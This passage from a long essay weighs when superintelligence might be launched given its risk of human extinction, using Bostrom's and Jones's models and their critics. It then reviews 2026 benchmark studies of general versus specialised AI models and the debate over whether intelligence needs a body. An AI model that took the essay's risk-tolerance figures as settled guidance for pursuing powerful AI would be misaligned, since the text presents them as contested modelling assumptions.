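| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 years |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 429 years |
| 100 years | 0.001% | 8% | 152 years |

On the person-affecting view, the last column determines the best delay, which is 9.4 years. On the impersonal view, the second column matters far more, so people should wait much longer, though not necessarily for ever, because other dangers could destroy civilisation in the meantime. If those dangers carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a safe superintelligence would remove them, the best delay would be about 38 years, by which time the risk from AI would have fallen to about 1 per cent.

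Giving later generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of catastrophe. Jones tested this by lowering the discount rate. With infinite wealth, γ at 2 and no improvement in mortality, the acceptable risk fell from 7 to 3 per cent. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But that result assumes that people can get the longer lives only by taking the risk now. If they could wait for a safer launch, later generations could have the longer lives with less risk.

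### The precautionary principle

Many people would reject this kind of calculation for a danger as serious as extinction. Under the precautionary principle, as governments adopted it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown it is safe. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it can be developed safely take a similar position.

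Bostrom considers the argument that exposing our species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible, and replies that "the baseline is not safe". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some danger, so a rule against dangerous options can forbid all of them. For example, a ban on superintelligence that might prevent human extinction might also prevent the discovery of a cure for a disease.

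The principle is more useful as a rule about irreversible choices. People can still launch later if they wait, but they can't undo an extinction. That is a good reason to wait while research is making the launch safer, provided that the pause doesn't become permanent. But waiting also has irreversible effects, because some people will die in the meantime.

### Preferences, children and consent

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does state this restriction clearly. He has also told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view and that its consequences are worth working out. But in the paper's conclusion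 he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence, which a reader could easily take as his overall verdict.

Even people who care only about those now alive have to consider what those people want, and many of them want their children to have long lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since young people with elderly parents have a reason to hurry and grandparents have a reason to wait. But Häggström notes that this covers only relatives who already exist, and critics in online discussions of the paper noted that it also leaves out the wish for humanity to survive. One critic calculated the effect of people giving up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example above, even this fairly modest concern for the future would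 extend the delay from 9.4 to about 19.5 years and reduce the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent.

Defenders reply that most people show little concern for the distant future in how they vote or spend money. In experiments by Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019), most people did not at first see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More did when the researchers asked them to think about long-term consequences. This suggests that people do care about the distant future but easily overlook it, so a model that leaves out this concern gives an incomplete account of what they want.

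Another objection is that the model's basic calculation gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a launch that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the survivors very long lives. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no one alive. Bostrom answers that the 97 per cent cut-off concerns only whether a launch raises life expectancy, not whether it is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. These distinctions are reasonable, but they mean that the cut-off should not be read as a moral limit.

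Häggström also thinks that such a launch would need informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that if people were asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would refuse even 1 per cent. Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that a patient can use a surgeon's estimates and still make the final decision. But a patient decides only for themselves, while a decision about a launch applies to everyone. No rule for making it can satisfy everyone, because a launch would impose the risk on people who had refused it and a ban would deny the benefits to people who wanted them.

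People's interests also differ depending on how long they have left to live. If the medicine added 20 years to every life, someone with ten years left would gain from a launch if the risk was below 67 per cent, but someone with 60 years left only if it was below 25 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, including many who are old or ill, favours an earlier launch.

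### Whether the medicine needs superintelligence

Both models give their highest limits when superintelligence greatly extends life, but neither shows that it would. Clinical trials would still take years, and some people might never be able to afford the treatment. But Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is so large that even a small chance of it raises the cut-off considerably. If a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering the treatment and otherwise changed nothing, the simple cut-off would still be 77 per cent. Anyone who doubts that a one-in-ten chance of stopping ageing justifies such a risk has reason to distrust how the model values very long lives.

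Several online critics argue that Bostrom offers a false choice between superintelligence and ordinary death, since researchers might extend life with narrower systems. He does consider this possibility. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause is normally 2.2 years. If other medicine cut the death rate to its lowest level as soon as AGI became available, it would be 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is or include that probability in his main results.

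Adding it to the simplest model makes a large difference, as do several other changes:

| Change to the simplest model | Highest risk at which launching now raises expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Extra years count for less, with γ at 0.26 | 93% |
| Other medicine has an even chance of giving the same long lives in 30 years | 74% |
| Other medicine is certain to do so | 51% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% |
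| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 33% |

These cut-offs compare launching now with never launching, so waiting may still be better when the risk is below them. They also treat death as the worst possible result. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable. Critics reply that survivors could live under permanent oppression, which might be worse than dying. A 10% chance of lives as bad as the hoped-for lives are good would cancel out the benefit of a 10% chance of the good ones.

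### The interests of the machines

Neither Bostrom's timing model nor Jones's includes the well-being of the machines. Bostrom mentions digital minds with moral status but sets them aside with other "arcane" matters. If such machines could be happy, a successful launch might create more value than either model shows, at least for people who count possible future lives. But a launch that was safe for humans might still be very bad if the machines could suffer.

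The pause Bostrom recommends would raise the same problem, because researchers would spend it confining, testing and altering a system that might have interests. Even a person-affecting view might have to count those interests, since the system would already exist.

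## Tests of general systems against specialised ones

If narrower systems could deliver the same medicine as a superintelligence, people would have less reason to risk catastrophe to get it. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers have compared today's general AI models with specialised ones in materials science, astronomy and medicine. Their results conflict, largely because the tests compare different things.

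### What a fair test needs

The general and specialised systems should face the same problems with the same tools and information. The problems should not favour either system, and the judges should not know which system wrote which answer. The systems should also match in size, running cost, the work that went into tuning them and the time allowed for reasoning. Most published comparisons do not match them on all of these.

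In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a small model sorted patients' requests more accurately than a general model about 70 times its size. But only the small model had been trained on that hospital's own data, as the study acknowledges. The result shows that the data was useful, but not that a general model would do worse after the same training. The small model also beat HuatuoGPT-II, which specialises in medicine as a whole, so a model can specialise in a field and still do worse at a particular job in it than a model trained for that job.

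The right comparison also depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether specialising a model improves it should test the same model before and after. A hospital deciding what to buy should compare the best systems it can afford, even if one is much larger than the other. A specialised model can outperform the model it was built from and still do worse than a larger general one.

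### A specialised model that caught up

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *FrontierMat*. They wrote 330 multiple-choice problems based on real materials research, including some unpublished work. One problem gives the measured strengths of several braided carbon-fibre materials and asks for the strength of another. The models had no tools. On problems with several correct options, a model earned half a point for choosing only some of them, but nothing if it chose any wrong option.

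The best general model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, scored 53.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.9 to 58.4. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, scored 36.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues then trained the small model on about 11 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than three quarters of them from materials research, and on sample questions and answers. Its score rose to 55.4 per cent, a statistical tie with GPT-6-Astra, since the difference is fewer than six problems.

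The small model kept most of its general ability:

| Test | Before specialising | After |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMat | 36.7% | 55.4% |
| MSQA (materials science) | 65.2% | 73.8% |
| MatSciBench (materials science) | 58.4% | 72.4% |
| MaScQA (materials science) | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.8% | 82.5% |
| Average of six general tests, including MMLU | 79.0% | 79.8% |

A fifth of the training text was general material. When Chen and colleagues left it out in trials with smaller models, those models got worse at mathematics, programming and Chinese. The specialised model is therefore still a general model with extra training. Its success suggests that a laboratory may not need the largest general model, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could do without general models.

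There are reasons to treat the tie with caution. The same team built the test and the specialised model. They kept the problems and answers out of the training data, but that data included about two million papers on composites and two-dimensional materials, so it may have contained some of the studies behind the problems. (GPT-6-Astra may have read some of them too.)

Part of the gain may also reflect skill at this kind of test. When general models got a multi-answer problem wrong, they had usually chosen a plausible option that the study did not support. GPT-6-Astra chose all the correct options and at least one wrong one on 19 per cent of these problems, compared with 5 per cent for the specialised model. Avoiding unsupported conclusions is useful in a laboratory, but it is different from knowing more about materials. The gains on MSQA and MatSciBench, which other researchers wrote, are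 better evidence that the model learned more about the field.

### Science tests that general models won

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, found that general models did much better than science-specialised ones. They tested the models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science that came with experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, while the four specialised models averaged 25.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9 per cent.

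All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern, and Han and colleagues warn that the groups also differ in size and training. The kind of question probably mattered too, because the most common cause of error was misreading exact values in an image, and extra training on chemistry papers won't help much with that.

The test also gives some evidence that problems crossing several fields are especially hard. The 28 models averaged 38.6 per cent accuracy on questions within one discipline and 32.0 per cent on questions spanning more than one. But these averages combine general and specialised models, so they don't show that general models do better on cross-disciplinary questions.

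In astronomy, the result depends on which general model one chooses for the comparison. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, used problems from the American astronomy Olympiad. An AI judge gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. On the 204 problems without images, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708 and AstroSage 70B, the best astronomy model, averaged 0.333. But AstroSage's developers had not started from a model as capable as GPT-5.5. The specialised models did better against general models of similar size:

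| Astronomy model | Score | General model of similar size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 0.333 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.260 |
| AstroSage 8B | 0.101 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 0.083 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.120 |

Even these comparisons depend on which general model is chosen and which model judges the answers. AstroSage 8B beat the general model in its row but scored lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is the same size. GPT-OSS 20B, a general model, scored 0.328, almost the same as AstroSage 70B, which has more than three times as many parameters. When Lama and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 0.488 and AstroSage 70B only to 0.363.

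Specialising can therefore improve a model and still leave it worse than a newer general one. Developers may have to repeat the specialised training each time a better general model appears. The specialised model in FrontierMat may have done well partly because it started from a recent general model.

### Clinical tools and general chatbots

Doctors can choose between general chatbots and dedicated tools such as OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature before answering. Blinded comparisons of the two have reached opposite conclusions.

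*AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems' treatment plans for 20 fictional patients. Seven specialists from German university hospitals ranked the plans. They put ChatGPT-5 Thinking first in 135 of 140 rankings, ahead of two dedicated medical tools, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers, mostly to 620 real questions from doctors. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won.

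The systems had changed between the two studies, since the German team collected its answers in September 2025 and the American team used versions from June 2026. The tasks also differed, since planning a whole course of treatment is not much like checking a drug's side effects. Length may also have mattered. Feng and colleagues found that physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and in the German study ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words and OpenEvidence's 322.

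The source of the questions may matter most. All 620 of Feng and colleagues' questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company ran the survey. On questions from HealthBench, an existing medical test, OpenEvidence's advantage in accuracy fell from 25 points to 14. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes another study, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, in which general models beat OpenEvidence. According to Feng and colleagues, that study's questions came from an institution's ChatGPT service. In both studies, the type of system that won was the one whose users had supplied the questions, perhaps because doctors ask each system the things they already know it does well.

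OpenEvidence called for the NYU study to be retracted, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. The lead researcher stood by the work and said the team had followed the journal's disclosure rules. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

Smaller medical studies are also divided:

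- *GastroGPT* (2025) introduced a model for stomach and bowel disease. Experts gave it 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models.
- *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which often came second.
- *PsychiatryBench* gives MedGemma an average of 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 per cent of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders but did worse at planning treatment, where it scored 81.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2.

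### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

General models have not made specialised systems obsolete in medical imaging. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models at tasks involving medical images, with only a slight loss of general ability. Its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

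That difference in cost matters most at large scale. If the expensive model cost 10 cents a scan, a million scans would cost $100,000, compared with $200 for the small model. A clinic with 100 scans would pay $10 for the expensive model or 2 cents for the small one, and would probably choose whichever was more accurate.

Hospitals also use imaging systems that are much narrower than MedGemma. Freudenberg and colleagues report that American regulators had cleared 1,357 medical devices with AI by the end of 2025, about three quarters of them for radiology. They also cite a study of more than 460,000 German mammograms in which screening with AI support found 17.6 per cent more cancers than standard screening without AI. This suggests that the specialised system was useful, but the study did not compare it with a general one.

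### Agents with every tool

An agent has to choose what to do as well as know the answer, and having more options can make it perform worse. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models from 2025 on 496 tasks in searching, programming, reasoning and using software tools. Each model first had only the tools for the kind of task it was doing, then the tools for every kind at once, a setting called General AgentBench.

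All ten models' average scores fell when they had access to every tool at once, by between 7 and 31 per cent. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, a loss of 23 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7 per cent, and it improved at searching because it could use tools meant for other tasks. In one case, an agent looking for details of a language model could query a library of models directly, whereas web searches had found only a brief description.

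This test compares each model with itself, so it is well matched. But it measures the effect of having more tools to choose from, not the effect of specialised training. Developers might avoid much of the loss by selecting suitable tools before the agent starts, and newer models may choose better.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let general and specialised agents compete. At each step, agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents that help produce good results grow rich. The system makes modified copies of these agents and removes those that run out of money.

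In a test of financial research, Qi and colleagues started with specialised agents that could each use one of four tools, then added a generalist that could use all four. The generalist's numbers rose briefly but soon fell back to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. They attribute this to the generalist's instructions becoming long and unfocused while the specialists' became more precise.

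All these agents ran on the same general model and differed only in their instructions and tools. The experiment therefore supports dividing work within a general system, but it doesn't show that narrow models are better. In a separate test of computer-chip design, a general agent working alone scored 43.1 on a measure of energy and time where lower is better, compared with 80.2 for DOSA, a method built for that task. The economy of agents did slightly better, at 39.3.

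### From test scores to decisions

A good test can help a laboratory or hospital choose a system for a particular job. In the German study, ChatGPT took an average of 159 seconds to answer and OpenEvidence took 9. A doctor planning cancer treatment can easily wait, but one who checks drug doses all day may not want to. Adam Rodman, a physician who spoke to Spichak, uses OpenEvidence for simple questions and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases. The choice also depends on regulation. Prof. Valmed has European certification as a medical device, and Freudenberg and colleagues note that the lack of such approval has limited the use of public chatbots with patients' data.

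The system with the higher score is not always the more useful one, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose two systems each judge 1,000 aircraft parts. One makes 100 errors, each of which rejects a good part and costs $1,000. The other makes 50 errors, each of which approves a faulty part and costs $100,000. The second system scores higher, but its errors cost $5 million in total, compared with $100,000 for the first.

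These tests give limited guidance on whether to build a more capable general agent. Most of them compare systems that only answer questions, so a win for the general model supports building a general tool as much as a general agent. Tests of agents measure how many tasks they complete, but not what they might do with the same skills outside the test.

A score also cannot show how much risk the benefits of a general system would justify, or whether a group of narrower systems could provide most of those benefits. Even within materials science, Chen and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model fit for unsupervised use, because its mistakes could waste expensive experiments or weaken safety-critical parts.

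## Whether general intelligence needs a body

The general models that did well on medical and scientific tests had learned from text and images, without ever examining a patient or bending a piece of carbon fibre. Many philosophers and roboticists have doubted that a system could become generally intelligent in this way. If they are right, building a highly capable general agent will require building a robot.

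The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean three things. A system might need a body to acquire intelligence, as a child learns about weight by dropping things. It might need one for its words to mean anything. Or it might need one to be useful, since some tasks, such as unblocking a drain, require physical action. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. A mathematician who becomes paralysed at 30 can still prove theorems, but learned to think while they had a working body. A robot that unblocks drains is useful whether or not its words mean anything to it.

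People also disagree about what counts as a body. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as being present in the physical world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, also includes simulated systems that sense and act within a simulated world's physics. A simulated mouse in a simulated maze has a body under the second definition but not the first, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

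### Acquiring intelligence

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of human intelligence is know-how rather than knowledge of facts. An experienced driver changes gear at the right moment without applying a rule, and couldn't fully state one. Dreyfus thought that people build up this know-how by having a body and living among other people, and that programmers could never write it all down.

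Dreyfus's doubts about the rule-based programs of the time proved largely justified. But neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, suggests that training on text may supply much of the background that Dreyfus had in mind. Chalmers cites work in which researchers adapted text-only models to control physical actions with brief further training.

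The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that sensing and movement took far longer to evolve than language, so they must be the hard part of intelligence. He expected reasoning to be fairly simple once they were in place. His robots of the 1980s had no central plan. One layer of control steered a robot around obstacles while another made it wander, and a robot called Herbert collected drinks cans from offices at MIT. This approach works well for simple robots, but a machine that only reacts to its surroundings can't plan a clinical trial. AI has also developed in the opposite order from the one Brooks expected, since machines could write essays before they could reliably clear a table.

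Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that every agent agreed to be intelligent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. They also suggest that a body might help because an agent that explores its surroundings learns the effects of its actions and can adjust when conditions change. This is plausible, but the examples are weak evidence, because every intelligent animal also uses oxygen and grew from a single cell, and few people think a machine must do the same.

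They add that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. If both kinds solved the same problems, the difference might matter morally, but not to someone who wanted a new drug. Pothos and Widdows go further and list embodiment among the essential ingredients of symphonies and complex scientific theories, along with invention, complex inference and self-awareness. But AI systems without bodies have already solved mathematical problems that people hadn't, so at least some intellectual achievements don't require a body.

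### The kitten carousel

The best-known experiment on learning through movement dates from 1963. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a carriage, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the sides apart.

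*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. General timidity or weakness can't explain that result, because the same animal both passed and failed.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original experiment, and one team suspected that the passive kittens were paying less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and let others start their own cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention learned to judge depth without walking. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that both kittens in a pair saw the same thing but the passive one had not yet learned to connect what it saw with how to move.

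All these kittens had bodies and senses, and the tests measured movement guided by sight, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a system can learn chemistry by reading. Children with severe physical disabilities are a closer comparison. Those with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy never walk unaided, but they generally develop normal intelligence. They can still see, hear, touch and talk to people, so their case shows only that normal intelligence can develop with much less movement than most children get.

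### How words get their meaning

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, and you could look them up forever without finding out which one stands for horses.

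*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution, which was to connect a basic set of symbols to the senses and build the rest from those. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra looks like a striped horse. *Language writ large* applies this view to ChatGPT. It holds that language models completely lack this connection to the senses but may do well anyway, because language on a very large scale has constraints of its own that make their output coherent.

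Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that people use "grounding" for at least five different things. For the word "horse", they would be:

- **Referential:** a connection to actual horses.
- **Sensorimotor:** a connection to how horses look and smell, and what riding one feels like.
- **Relational:** a connection to other words, such as "mare" and "gallop".
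- **Communicative:** agreement between speakers about what they are discussing.
- **Epistemic:** a connection to stored facts about horses.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Even a mental image of a horse is a representation that has to refer to something.

On their account, referential grounding requires a chain of causes that connects the word to the thing, and a history of learning or selection that makes some uses of the word correct and others mistaken. Language models can be connected to things through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned the word from others, who learned it from people who had handled it. A language model adds one more link to that chain. The standard of correctness can come from training in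 which people rate the model's answers and reward true ones. This training gives the answers the function of describing the world accurately, so an inaccurate answer counts as a mistake.

Raters reward answers they believe, so they can reward false ones. If every rater shared a mistake, the training would reward the model for repeating it. Checking answers against experiments, or running the programs a model has written, would be more reliable than raters' judgment, and neither requires the model to have a body.

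Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that having a body isn't enough to ground a system's words. In SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, a language model turned a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. But the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the body did nothing to ground the model's words. In another experiment, an agent in a virtual room learned the names of unfamiliar objects and earned rewards for picking up the right ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider that agent's words grounded, at least in its virtual world.

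Part of a model's grounding may come from the structure of language. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations. In one test, after researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with codes for their amounts of red, green and blue, it did well at giving codes for other names. But structure alone can't settle what the words mean. Swapping every colour code for its opposite would leave all the distances between colours the same, so those distances can't determine which point is red.

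### Thinking without senses

Chalmers asks whether a being that had never had senses could think. He argues that it could do arithmetic, think "I exist", and form theories about what causes its thoughts, but that it couldn't fully grasp what red or pain is, or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could read and write, it could learn about particular people and things, such as Barack Obama or water, much as we learn about people we have never met.

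Chalmers argues that we can imagine a being that thinks without senses, and that no known fact about thinking rules it out. This answers the claim that such thought is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a thinker, and Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think. He accepts that a human born with no working senses would probably never learn to think, so a body might be necessary for a baby to develop thought even if it isn't necessary for every possible mind.

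In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) takes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson the related argument that people build abstract ideas from bodily experience. For example, we say that prices rise and that we grasp an idea. Bodily experience may explain how humans formed such ideas, but a student can learn economics without thinking about height, and a model can learn from text how the metaphors work.

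### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth can learn a lot about how things look. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 of them and two groups of sighted adults to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size. Blind and sighted people largely agreed on shape, texture and size, but not on colour.

That was surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had simply memorised what others told them, they should have done best on colour. Their errors suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur.

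In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. Blind people seem to have learned from language why things have the colours they do better than they learned which colours those are. But the blind adults could still touch, hear and move, so the study shows that people can do without one sense, but doesn't show that they could do without all of them.

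### What language models miss

Language models allow a more extreme test, because some have learned from text alone. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and compared the answers with people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another:

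| Type of feature | Example | Comparisons in which the model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement | How exciting is a flower? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do you experience a flower with your torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives the correlations between each model's ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 means the model ranked the words exactly as people did. The correlation for visual experience rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4, and the correlation for actions with the feet and legs rose from 0.38 to 0.58. GPT-4 improved most on the features most closely related to vision, which suggests that learning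 from images helped. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI had not published, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, narrowed the gap between a language model and people without giving the model a body. They trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words and tested it on 1,572 words. The similarity between the model's and people's groupings of words by sensory and motor features rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised it to 0.58 and also improved the model's answers about movement.

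When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, it improved much less. Some of the gain from training on ratings may therefore be skill at rating words. The method also depends on ratings from people, who have bodies, although a developer would need to collect them only once.

Text alone teaches models a good deal about other aspects of concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) asked models to name objects from their descriptions, and found that predicting language can produce human-like concepts. The two sets of results are compatible, because recognising a rose from its description is a different task from judging how strongly people associate roses with smell. Ciaccio and Rinaldi add in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025) that language may already contain so much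 sensory information that there is no sharp line between linguistic and sensory knowledge.

How much these gaps matter depends on the work. A model that misjudges how people experience smells would be a poor adviser to a perfume maker but could still be excellent at mathematics.

### Whether sight and action improve reasoning

If a model needs sight to think well, adding sight should improve its answers even to questions that aren't about anything visible. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without vision on a range of exams. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. On the quantitative section of the GRE, which is scored from 130 to 170, the version with vision scored 163 and the other scored 157. Some exam questions included images, so part of that small gain may have come from being able to see them.

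Chalmers predicts that the advantage would disappear if both models had the same information, for example if the text-only model received every image as a written description. This makes sense for a very capable model that can read descriptions of any length. In practice, a written description of a brain scan may leave out an important shadow.

Training a model to control a robot has not reliably made it better at language either. Google's PaLM-E (2023) combined a language model with images and robot data. The smallest version lost about 87 per cent of its original language-generation performance, while the largest lost only about 4 per cent. In this case the benefit went mainly the other way, because what the model had learned from language and images helped it with the robot tasks.

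Acting through software has produced clearer gains. Ma and Narayanan cite Toolformer, a language model that improved by learning when to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. A programming agent also learns from its actions when it runs its code and reads the error messages. If acting on the world helps a system reason, it can get some of that benefit without a body.

### Ma and Narayanan's four abilities

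Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* tries to settle the question by listing what intelligence consists of and asking whether each part needs a body:

| Ability | What it requires, according to Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|
| Motivation | A connection to something outside the symbols that makes some outcomes better than others |
| Prediction | Only enough data |
| Understanding causes | Acting in a consistent environment, which can be digital |
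| Learning from experience | A way to tell good outcomes from bad, and a way to improve |

They conclude that intelligence doesn't need a body because none of the four abilities does. They compare their list with five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and argue that anything with all four abilities would meet all five definitions.

A program that learns Go by playing against itself seems to have all four abilities on the list. It has a goal, predicts how a game will continue, discovers which moves lead to a win, and improves with experience. But it can only play Go, and Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, which the four abilities don't guarantee. The argument therefore shows only that some intelligence needs no body, which Go programs had already shown. To reach a conclusion about *general* intelligence,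 Ma and Narayanan would have to add breadth as a requirement, and the answer would then depend on whether the range of tasks included physical ones such as plumbing.

The most useful part of the argument that intelligence needs a body is its account of causes. Suppose 80 per cent of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't. The drug may still be useless. Suppose also that 90 per cent of mild cases and 50 per cent of severe ones recover with or without it. If three quarters of the treated patients had mild cases and only one quarter of the untreated did, the recovery rates would still be 80 and 60 per cent. An agent that could assign the drug at random would find about the same recovery rate in both groups. It could do this through a hospital's computer system, without a body.

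Ma and Narayanan are right that someone has to interact with the world to find out what causes what, but it doesn't have to be the system that uses the knowledge. An agent can learn that a drug is useless by reading a report of a well-run trial. Most people learned that smoking causes cancer in a similar way.

Dreyfus objected that computers work with separate symbols while reality is continuous. Ma and Narayanan reply that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal if they are frequent enough. A CD, for example, stores 44,100 samples a second, enough to capture every pitch people can hear. That answers the objection in principle, but nobody has recorded touch and movement as completely as a CD records music.

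They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because realistic digital environments are hard to build. This already looks doubtful, since the most general agents of 2026 work mainly through software. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to get an intuitive grasp of the physical world. Computer models have learned something about how objects fall and collide from videos, but this takes far more data and computing power than learning by handling the objects would.

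### Moravec's paradox

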